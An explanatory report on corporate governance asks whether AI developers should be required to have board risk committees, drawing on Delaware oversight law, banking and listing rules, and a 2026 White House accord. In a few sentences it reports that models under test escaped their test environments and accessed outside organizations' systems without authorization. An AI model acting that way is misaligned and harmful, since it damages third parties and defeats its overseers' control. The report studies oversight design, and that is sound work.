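# Requiring AI developers to have a board risk committee

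## What a board risk committee is and what directors owe

A board risk committee is a standing group of company directors who oversee how managers identify and limit the company's risks. US banking law requires large banks to have one. In September 2026, six AI companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) told the White House that an independent board committee should oversee their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation.

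The corporate counsel Patrick Meson noted in a 2026 guide for boards that no federal statute prescribes how a company must govern its AI systems. No federal statute requires AI developers as a class to have a risk committee, either. Whether a statute should require one, and what that statute should say, depends partly on what a risk committee can do and what duties directors already have without one.

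### The board and its committees

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who together form the board. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and leaves nearly everything else to managers. The draft of COSO's *Corporate Governance Framework* (2025), sponsored by a group of American accounting and audit associations, also has the board oversee the work and executives carry it out. Most directors serve part-time and get most of what they know about the company from the people they are supposed to oversee.

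A board can hand part of its work to a committee of a few directors, who meet separately and can study a subject in more depth than the full board has time for. The board sets out in a charter who may sit on the committee, how often it meets, what it must review and what powers it has. One risk committee may therefore be able to hire its own experts, question any employee and stop a product release, while another may be entitled only to receive a quarterly presentation and make recommendations. Unless an outside rule fixes the terms, the full board can usually rewrite the charter or replace the members at any time.

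An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its managers, though the definition varies with the applicable rule. Stock exchanges use fixed tests, such as whether the director recently worked for the company. Delaware judges look at the whole relationship and ask whether the director could be impartial about the particular matter.

Courts may look closely at a director's personal ties when judging independence, as Strine (2019) did in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, a Delaware Supreme Court opinion about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. The issue was whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could impartially consider suing the chief executive, Paul Kruse. According to the complaint, Kruse's father hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981 and promoted him to chief financial officer five years later, and the Kruse family led a campaign that raised over $450,000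 to name a college building after him. The lower court saw a sign of independence in Rankin's earlier vote against Kruse's wishes on whether the chief executive should also chair the board. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) recounts that the Supreme Court disagreed, finding that one contrary vote did not outweigh the loyalty Rankin had built up over his career.

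A director can be independent of managers and pass every fixed test of independence, yet still depend on a controlling shareholder to keep the seat. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to choose or remove the directors. Founders who have sold most of the company often keep this power by holding shares that carry extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### How a warning reaches the committee

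In 2026, several of the six companies disclosed incidents in which a model under test reached beyond its test environment into someone else's computers. Most listed companies would route a report of such an incident using what auditors call the three lines model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes and applies to AI.

The engineers who ran the test are the first line. They are responsible for the risk, so they contain the incident, record it and repair the fault. Risk managers are the second line. They advise the engineers, but they also challenge the engineers' account of how serious the incident was and whether the repair will hold. At many companies they work under a chief risk officer.

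The risk managers measure the incident against the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed in advance to accept in pursuit of its aims. The board has to define this specifically enough for risk managers to apply it. For example, it could bar any model above a given capability from running with live internet access until outside testers have tried and failed to break its containment. A statement that the company takes security seriously is too vague to use. If the incident crossed the board's limit, the report goes to the committee, whether or not the engineers think it worth the directors' time.

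Internal audit is the third line. Its staff do not run tests or set limits. Some months later, they might pull a sample of incidents and check whether engineers recorded them all, whether risk managers graded them by the company's own rules, and whether the promised repair is in place. Schuett uses the term strictly, to mean a standing unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, not just any check a company makes on itself. So the committee hears about the incident from the risk managers, and hears from internal audit whether the process behind that report is reliable. Outside auditors may add their own opinion. The directors can then press for answers, set a deadline, take the matter to the full board or, if their charter allows it, halt the work.

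A warning can get lost at any of these handovers. At Blue Bell, managers received test reports showing listeria in some of the plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of it. Schuett wants AI developers to adopt internal audit, but concedes that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognize an ineffective practice. The last problem is probably the most troublesome for AI, because Schuett describes the risks of frontier models as inherently difficult to assess. A committee may receive a clean report only because nobody involved in producing it knew what to look for.

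Several other bodies do work that sounds similar. An audit committee is also made up of directors, but it mainly oversees financial reporting and the auditors. At many listed companies it also oversees risk, and internal audit typically reports to it. A management safety committee is made up of executives and senior staff, who may know far more than any director about whether a model is ready for release, but they work for the chief executive, who can usually overrule them. An outside ethics panel is somewhat independent but can only advise, and its members are not directors and owe the company none of a director's duties. Google announced such a panel for AI in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to some of its members.

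### What Delaware law already requires

Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are Delaware corporations, according to Meson, so Delaware judges have made much of the American law on directors' duties. Companies incorporated elsewhere are subject to their own state's law.

Delaware courts defer to directors' decisions by default. Under the business judgment rule, they consider whether the directors acted in good faith and by a rational process, not whether the decision was a good one. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, William Allen, who then headed Delaware's business court, wrote that a judge may think a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable (Allen, 1996). He thought judges and juries were ill-equipped to second-guess business choices, and added that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have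 elected other directors. If an AI developer's risk committee reads a warning about a model, debates it in earnest and votes for release anyway, the rule will ordinarily protect its members, provided the release breaks no law.

The rule covers decisions, but the directors in Allen's case had not made one. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It had contracts with doctors, some of whom prescribed its products to their patients, and in 1994 federal prosecutors charged it with paying for referrals. The case cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had said that a board need not install "a corporate system of espionage" without cause for suspicion, which favored the directors, but Allen read that precedent narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise without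 timely information, and that federal sentencing guidelines had since raised the penalties for corporate crime while rewarding companies that had programs to detect it. Directors must therefore try in good faith to make sure that the company has a reporting system they judge adequate. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty.

Caremark's own directors easily met the standard. In February 1993, the board's ethics committee reviewed an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls. The first indictment came eighteen months later, over payments that allegedly ran from 1986 through 1993. Allen judged the shareholders' claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement whose benefits he thought very modest. It included a new Compliance and Ethics Committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four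 times a year. This founding case gives little support to anyone who hopes much from committees, because the directors had a committee, an outside auditor and legal advice, and still did not know the specifics of the payments that led to the charges.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that the duty of oversight is part of a director's duty of loyalty. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. As Meson explains, the link to loyalty affects whether directors can be made to pay damages, because companies routinely shield them from damages for carelessness but Delaware law does not allow the same for disloyalty.

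The Blue Bell case was about a board accused of having no system for overseeing food safety. Listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people in 2015. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants, laid off over a third of its workers and had to accept new investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders. One of them sued. The lower court dismissed the suit because it thought Blue Bell had safety controls and the shareholder was only complaining that they had failed. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that food safety is a central compliance issue for a company that makes only ice cream, yet the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on it, no process for the full board to discuss it, and no protocol for managers to report on it. According to an analysis on JD Supra, Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal monitoring rules did not help, because it did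 not show that the directors were monitoring anything. An AI developer that files every safety document a regulator asks for could be in the same position if none of them reach the board. Delaware judges have since applied the reasoning to Boeing's directors and, in a 2023 case about McDonald's, extended the duty to executives within their own areas of responsibility.

Suits of this kind still rarely succeed. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* traces the difficulty to two hurdles. First, the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their duty; ordinary negligence is not enough. Second, because the claim belongs to the company, whose board would normally decide whether to bring it, the shareholder must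 first show that a majority of the directors could not judge that question impartially. Rankin's friendships mattered because the shareholder needed eight compromised directors and, in the lower court's view, had seven. The ruling in *Marchand* settled only that the case could go forward. Allen defended the high bar, arguing that qualified people would otherwise be less willing to serve. Courts have grown more receptive in recent years, but Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, from June 2026, found no final Delaware decision applying the duty to a failure of AI governance.

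The duty also does not require a committee. Strine counted the lack of one among several gaps, and filling a different gap might have been enough. The court said directors have "great discretion" over how they monitor, so long as they try. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* accordingly advised food companies either to appoint a committee or to put safety on the board's agenda periodically. Meson takes the stricter view that a board must have its own structure for monitoring a risk critical to the business and cannot leave managers to decide what to report. Even that structure could take different forms, and a regular briefing to the full board, recorded in minutes, would probably be enough.

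The existing duty may also fall short as a safety rule for AI. Allen tied liability to losses from breaking "applicable legal standards", and both Caremark and Blue Bell operated under detailed federal regulation. A shareholder of an AI developer has fewer rules to cite. Strine's broader version also covers a company's "operational viability", and a court might well find that a model breaking into outside systems threatens that. But any damages would go to the company, not to the people the model had harmed.

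Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens what directors must consider. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding document. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty, and the legal form does not require a risk committee.

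## Existing rules for banks and listed companies

Delaware law lets directors choose how to monitor a company's central risks. Many other rules narrow that choice in one of three ways. A committee rule requires a company to set up a committee of directors, and usually specifies who may sit on it and what they must review. A board-duty rule gives the directors particular tasks, such as approving a security plan, but lets them decide whether to do the work together or through a committee. A disclosure rule lets a company arrange its board as it likes but requires it to tell investors what it has done.

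| Kind | Rule | Whom it covers | What it compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Dodd-Frank Act, section 165(h), and Regulation YY (US) | Parent companies of banks, from $50 billion in assets | A separate risk committee with an independent chair |
| Committee | Capital Requirements Directive, Article 76 (EU) | Significant banks | A risk committee without executives |
| Committee | SEC Rule 10A-3 (US) | Listed companies | An independent audit committee |
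| Committee | New York Stock Exchange, section 303A.07 | Companies listed there | Discussion of risk policy by the audit committee |
| Committee | SEBI Regulation 21 (India) | The 1,000 largest listed companies | A risk committee that covers cybersecurity |
| Board duty | OCC heightened standards (US) | Large national banks | Board oversight of the bank's risk framework |
| Board duty | DORA, Article 5 (EU) | Financial companies | Board approval and oversight of technology risk management |
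| Board duty | NIS2, Article 20 (EU) | Companies in critical sectors | Board approval of security measures, and training |
| Board duty | Part 500 (New York) | Financial companies licensed by the state | Board oversight of cybersecurity |
| Disclosure | Walker Review (UK) | The largest listed banks and life insurers | A risk committee, or an explanation for not having one |
| Disclosure | SEC Regulation S-K, Item 407(h) (US) | Public companies | A description of the board's role in overseeing risk |
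| Disclosure | SEC cybersecurity rule of 2023 (US) | Public companies | A description of the board's oversight of cybersecurity |

### Risk committees at banks

After the British government rescued several banks in the financial crisis, the prime minister asked the banker David Walker in February 2009 to review how bank boards worked. Walker's *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009) recommended that every bank and life insurer in the FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest listed companies have a board risk committee, separate from the audit committee. The committee would advise the board on the bank's current risks and on how much risk to accept in future. Before a big acquisition or sale, it would make sure someone had examined the risks. A chief risk officer, independent of every business unit, would report to the committee as well as to the chief executive or finance chief,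 and removing the officer would require the board's agreement. The annual report would list the committee's members, the number of its meetings and any outside advice it took.

Walker wanted these recommendations to work on a "comply or explain" basis, under which a company either follows a code or tells its shareholders why it has not. A bank could therefore lawfully go without a risk committee if it explained why, so the review belongs with the disclosure rules. Walker proposed a new statute only for publishing high pay.

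Walker showed this restraint because his review had concluded that the main failings of bank boards had much more to do with behavior than with organization. On many boards, nobody had properly challenged the executives before a major decision, and Walker doubted that regulators could make directors do so by rule. He thought a director with financial experience and an independent mind was far more valuable than one who was formally independent but knew less. He also expected several of a major bank's outside directors to give the bank at least 30 to 36 days a year. The law firm Mayer Brown warned that having a risk committee may lead the other directors to treat risk as a matter for specialists. British regulators nonetheless made the committee compulsory at significant banks a few years after the review, when they implemented an EU directive.

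In 2010, the US Congress made risk committees mandatory without trying a voluntary stage first. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the financial crisis, directed the Federal Reserve to require a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company (a parent company that owns one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. The statute gives little detail about the committee, which must oversee risk management across the whole enterprise, include as many independent directors as the Federal Reserve thinks appropriate, and have at least one expert who has managed risk at large, complex firms. The Federal Reserve's first version of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*, used the same $10 billion threshold.

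In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold for requiring a risk committee to $50 billion, although the Federal Reserve may still require one at smaller listed companies. The same law raised the general threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter bank standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, while giving the Federal Reserve some discretion to apply them to smaller banks. The risk committee was one of the few requirements that Congress kept mandatory for midsize banks. The Federal Reserve adjusted its own rule the next year in *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies* (Federal Register, 2019).

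That rule, part of the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, now has two versions. Section 252.22 (*Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) covers companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. Section 252.33 (*Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, in the continuously updated eCFR) covers larger ones. Both were still in force in July 2026. They are almost identical in wording, except that the committee at a larger company must also oversee liquidity, meaning the company's ability to find cash when needed, and approve an emergency funding plan every year. Both versions also cover unlisted companies, which the statute does not require. A company that grows past $50 billion has about two years to comply.

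A bank's board must approve a written charter for its risk committee. The committee must report directly to the board, and overseeing risk must be its "sole and exclusive function". A bank therefore cannot assign risk oversight to its audit committee, as many listed companies in other industries do.

The chair must be independent. The rule excludes anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years, and close relatives of anyone who has been an executive officer in that time. A chair at a listed company must also meet the ordinary definition of an independent director, and an unlisted company must satisfy the Federal Reserve that its chair would do so. The rule contains no such test for the other members. Although it describes the committee as independent, its membership clause does not bar the chief executive from serving.

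At least one committee member must have experience in identifying, assessing and managing risk at large, complex financial firms. Congress wrote only "firms", but the Federal Reserve added "financial", so a career spent managing safety at nuclear plants would not count. This member does not have to be independent.

The committee must meet at least once a quarter and keep full records of its meetings, including its decisions about risk. Bank examiners can use those records to find out what the directors heard and when.

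Most of what the committee hears comes from the chief risk officer, whom the company must appoint and who needs the same kind of experience as the committee's expert. The officer oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, monitors whether business units stay within them, and must report weak controls and emerging risks to the committee, which receives these reports at least quarterly. The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. If the officer answered to the chief executive alone, warnings might never reach the board. The company must also set the officer's pay so that it does not discourage an objective view of the risks. However, the rule does not restrict who may dismiss the officer, so a chief executive who cannot block a report may still be able to dismiss the officer who wrote it.

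The committee approves the company's risk policies and reviews them periodically, but Regulation YY gives it few other powers. The rule does not provide a veto over transactions, a budget for outside experts or a right to publish findings, though a board may add any of these in the charter. In effect, the rule ensures that the committee regularly receives information about risk but lets it decide how to respond.

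The Federal Reserve has extended the requirement to the parents of savings institutions with $50 billion or more in assets, under eCFR's *Risk committee requirement for covered savings and loan holding companies*. Foreign banks get more latitude. eCFR's *Risk-committee requirements for foreign banking organizations* requires a foreign bank with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets to certify each year that a committee of its global board oversees the risks of its US operations.

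Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in 2013, is stricter in several respects. It requires a risk committee at banks that are significant in size, internal organization and the nature and complexity of their business. It sets no threshold in euros, so supervisors must judge borderline cases. They may also let a less significant bank combine its risk and audit committees. No executive may sit on the risk committee, and every member, not just one, must know enough to understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy.

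The directive also gives the directors more control over information. They decide what they receive about risk, in what form and how often, and they can consult outside experts. The head of risk can take concerns straight to the non-executive directors and cannot be removed by managers without their approval, which fills the gap in the American rule. The full board keeps overall responsibility for risk even where a committee exists, which partly answers Mayer Brown's worry, at least on paper.

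### Committees at other listed companies

Outside banking, US law generally requires listed companies to have an audit committee but not a risk committee. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, implemented the act's audit committee provision through Rule 10A-3. The rule bars stock exchanges from listing companies that do not comply, so a company that refuses to have a proper audit committee could lose its listing, a far more serious threat to most boards than a fine.

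Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director. Members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliates of it, which includes people who control the company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting, and it can hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. These powers are stronger than those Regulation YY gives a bank's risk committee. If a company has no audit committee, the law treats the entire board as one, so every director must be independent. A newly listed company has a year to meet the independence requirement for all members.

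The rule also applies to companies with a controlling shareholder. The main exchanges exempt these companies from several other standards, including the requirement that most directors be independent, but they cannot waive Rule 10A-3. Meta must therefore have a wholly independent audit committee even though Mark Zuckerberg controls the company.

Rule 10A-3 covers accounts and auditors. The New York Stock Exchange goes somewhat further. Section 303A.07 of its manual requires the audit committee to discuss the company's policies for assessing and managing risk. The exchange's commentary assigns risk management to the chief executive and senior managers, and directs the committee to the company's major financial exposures. If another body handles most of the company's risk assessment and management, the committee need only review the process in a general way. An audit committee could comply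 with one discussion a year. The section also requires every listed company to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia trade, has no equivalent of either requirement.

India has gone much further than the United States. Regulation 21 of the listing rules issued by its securities regulator, SEBI, requires the 1,000 largest listed companies by market value to have a risk management committee, whatever their industry. The committee must have at least three members, most of them directors, including one independent director. Senior executives may fill the remaining seats. The committee must meet at least twice a year. The board sets most of the committee's duties, but they must include cybersecurity. The committee can demand information from any employee and bring in outside experts. It also reviews the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk officer, if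 the company has one.

The Indian rule is stricter for companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes, requiring independent directors to make up at least two-thirds of the risk committee. None of the American or European rules described here sets stricter membership requirements for such companies. The Indian clause does not change who elects the directors, so it reduces a founder's influence over the committee but does not end it.

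The Indian rule is the closest existing model for a general requirement on large companies, but it is fairly loose, because at most companies a committee with one independent director can satisfy it. American lawmakers have otherwise required risk or safety committees in particular industries, as California did with its electric utilities.

### Duties on the whole board

Rules about technology risk usually address the board as a whole. The most detailed is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. Article 5 makes a company's management body (its board or equivalent) ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. The directors must set the level of technology risk the company will tolerate, approve its internal audit plans for technology and its plans for keeping systems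 running in an emergency, review the budget, and make sure they receive reports of serious incidents.

Article 5 of DORA also requires directors to keep their own knowledge up to date, including through regular training. This raises the minimum level of knowledge for every director, whereas Regulation YY, the American bank rule, puts a single expert on a committee. The advantage of a training duty is that no director can leave technology to a colleague, but a short course is unlikely to equip a lawyer or a retired banker to question a specialist closely.

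NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, applies similar ideas to a much wider range of companies, including those in energy, transport, health, cloud computing and data centers. An AI developer that sells cloud services in Europe could well fall under it. Article 20 requires the management body to approve the company's cybersecurity measures and oversee how managers carry them out, and its members must take training. Member states must also make it possible to hold those members liable when the company breaks the directive's security requirements. For the most important companies, authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who fails to fix violations. Because NIS2 is a directive, it depends on national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. In May 2025, the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 member states to finish.

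New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. A 2023 amendment added an explicit board duty to its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500. The "senior governing body", which can be the board or a suitable board committee, must oversee cybersecurity risk, regularly review managers' reports and confirm that the security program has enough resources. The chief information security officer must report to that body in writing at least once a year, and promptly when a serious problem arises.

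An earlier draft of the New York amendment would have required boards to have sufficient expertise or get advice from people who did. The final text requires "sufficient understanding", which directors may acquire with the help of advisers. Another clause gives Part 500 much of its force. It requires the company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief, but not the board, to sign a yearly statement to the regulator. They must either certify that the company materially complied or admit that it did not and identify where it fell short.

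In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" for the largest of them. As OCC (2025) explains, these guidelines set minimum standards for a bank's risk framework and for the board's oversight of it. They apply to the bank itself, while the Federal Reserve's committee rule, Regulation YY, applies to its parent, so a large banking group may have to meet both.

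These duties apply whether or not the company has a risk committee. A board could comply with DORA by discussing technology at its ordinary meetings, and a small company may be better off doing so. But a regulator may then find it harder to tell whether the directors have done the work. Anyone can check whether a committee exists and how often it met, but until something goes wrong, whether a full board "oversaw" a security program is a matter of opinion.

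### Rules that compel only disclosure

The SEC has taken the lightest approach to risks beyond accounting. Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, its main list of what public companies must disclose, dates from December 2009, a month after Walker reported. It requires a company to describe the extent of its board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board carries out that role, and how this affects its leadership structure, but it does not prescribe any particular arrangement. Many companies say little more than that the full board oversees risk with help from the audit committee, which the rule allows.

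In July 2023 the SEC added a rule on cybersecurity. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe in its annual report how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, to name any committee responsible for it, and to explain how that committee or the board learns about the risk. The company must also describe management's role and the relevant expertise of the managers in charge. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, also part of the rule, requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

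The SEC's original proposal, from March 2022, would have required companies to disclose more about their boards. A company would have had to name any director with expertise in cybersecurity, describe that expertise, and disclose how often the board discussed the subject. The proposal would not have forced a company to appoint an expert, but the lack of one would have been visible in its filing, and many commenters feared that this would pressure companies to recruit one. The proposal provided that naming a director as an expert would not increase that person's liability.

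The SEC dropped both items. On expertise, it accepted that managers design and run most cybersecurity processes, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee them without being specialists. This reasoning conflicts with Dodd-Frank, in which Congress required a bank's risk committee to include an expert. It also differs from the SEC's approach to accounting, where a public company must disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. The SEC may have been right to treat cybersecurity differently, because a requirement for experts works better where there are enough of them. Accounting is a long-established profession with many retired practitioners available to serve on boards. Experts on the safety of advanced AI models are even scarcer than cybersecurity experts, and many of them work for the developers.

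### What regulators loosened in 2025 and 2026

American bank regulators have recently been cutting back governance rules. In March 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, withdrew a 2023 proposal for banks with at least $10 billion in assets in *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices*. According to Steptoe's *FDIC Board of Directors Rolls Back Several Biden-Era Rulemaking Actions*, the proposal would have created mandatory guidelines on the duties, composition and committees of bank boards. The FDIC said its expectations were "overly prescriptive and process-oriented", ABA Banking Journal reported. The proposal had never taken effect, so withdrawing it did not change banks' existing obligations.

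In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations were highly complex or unusually risky. It argued that the change would reduce the burden on other banks and focus attention on those that could do the most harm to the banking system. In March 2026 the OCC also rescinded its guidelines on how banks with at least $100 billion in assets should plan for recovery from severe stress, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026).

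In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The standards also limit examiners' "lookbacks" (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The Federal Reserve is moving in the same direction. In the speech *Modernizing Financial Regulation*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve official in charge of bank supervision, pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. In Bowman's view, so many findings had not helped supervisors identify and act on the risks that mattered.

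Bowman wants examiners' concerns that fall short of a violation to appear as milder "supervisory observations", which could weaken the committee rule without changing its text. The rule's requirements for a charter, quarterly meetings and records all concern process. A bank with no risk committee would still be violating Regulation YY, and the Federal Reserve could act on that. But an examiner may now have less leverage over a bank whose committee meets on schedule and asks no hard questions.

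The Federal Reserve also plans to revise its size thresholds. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that banks would have to be bigger before tougher standards applied. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman told Congress in December that the Federal Reserve was developing a proposal to update the fixed dollar thresholds in the regulations it alone issues and to adjust them every five years. She argues that more banks exceed a fixed threshold every year because prices rise and the economy grows, even if the banks are no riskier.

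Regulation YY is a Federal Reserve regulation, so the proposal could affect it. But Congress wrote the $50 billion threshold for listed bank holding companies into the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve cannot raise it alone. It could, for instance, exempt unlisted companies, which it chose to include on its own initiative. Congress may also act. Banking Dive reported that two senior House Republicans, French Hill and Andy Barr, had proposed a package that would tie asset thresholds to nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation.

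In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins began reexamining all of Regulation S-K, including Item 407(h) and the cybersecurity disclosures in Item 106, to remove material that investors do not need. Banking groups had petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the four-day incident report, but not the description of the board's role.

In the EU, the loosening has mostly concerned paperwork and smaller companies. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025 proposed a single place for companies to file the incident reports that NIS2, DORA and other laws require. In January 2026 the Commission proposed further amendments to NIS2 that would lighten compliance for smaller companies. Neither proposal was aimed at the directors' duties in Article 20 of NIS2 and Article 5 of DORA. For banks, the EU has added to the board's duties through amendments to the Capital Requirements Directive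 that member states had to apply from January 2026. Article 76 now also requires boards to plan for environmental, social and governance risks.

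## What AI developers are now asked to set up

Regulators did not write these banking and listing rules for AI developers. The texts that do address AI developers are newer and mostly weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, explicitly calls for a board committee but has no legal force. An EU code of practice, backed by the threat of fines, comes close to asking for one. Laws in California and New York let developers decide almost everything about their own governance.

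### The Accord's four layers

The Accord has under 400 words and four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and some accounts call it by that name. It followed a series of security incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

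Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's wording. The first layer is internal controls. During training and after release, the company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any faults get fixed. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. The fourth layer is the board committee.

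The first two layers loosely resemble the three lines model, but the Accord merges the second and third lines (risk management and internal audit) into one "internal team". It does not require this team to be independent of the managers whose work it checks. The fourth layer mentions internal auditors, although none of the earlier layers asks for an internal audit unit in Schuett's strict sense. A company could probably satisfy the text with a safety team that reports to its head of research.

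### What the committee would do

According to Webindia123, each company must designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to supervise the people who run the controls, as well as internal and external auditors and evaluators. All of them report to the committee, which also ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

The reporting line is the best part of the clause. Directors would hear from engineers, internal checkers and outside auditors, whereas directors of a large US bank hear mainly from a chief risk officer. This would make it harder for a manager to hide a bad test result. The need for such a line was obvious on the day of the signing. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Company emails showed executives pressing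 for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee by then, so having one evidently does not guarantee that executives will heed a warning.

As written, the Accord's duty to ensure repairs is stronger than anything in Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve's rule for large banks, which leaves the response to the committee. But the Accord does not give the committee the power to enforce repairs, and it does not mention stopping a release, hiring experts or setting deadlines for managers. Part-time directors can demand a repair, but whether it happens depends on people who work for the chief executive. A company that wanted its committee to fulfil this duty would have to add these powers to the committee's charter.

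The Accord also does not define "independent". A director can pass the stock exchanges' fixed tests, the obvious definition to borrow, and still owe the seat to a controlling shareholder. The word "designate" seems to allow a company to give the job to its existing audit committee, which Regulation YY forbids at large banks. The Accord does not set a minimum number of meetings or ask for a member who understands AI, and it does not require the committee to keep records or publish anything.

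It is also unclear which board must act. Google signed, but its listed parent is Alphabet. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of SpaceX directors may have to consider rockets and satellites as well as models. A committee at the AI business itself could concentrate on models but would probably have less say over money and staff.

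### Who signed, and what happens if they break their word

Two large developers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. Both companies build their own models and also rent computing power to other developers. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. These ten principles for responsible AI grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

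The Accord seems to have come together in about a week. Stan, drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The haste may explain some of the gaps. Still, Zuckerberg, who did the most to shape this promise of independent oversight, was a controlling shareholder, and the text does not address whether a committee is independent of such shareholders.

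The Accord sets no penalties, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber and colleagues reported. He also listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that the list left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which usually acts when a company breaks a public promise to consumers.

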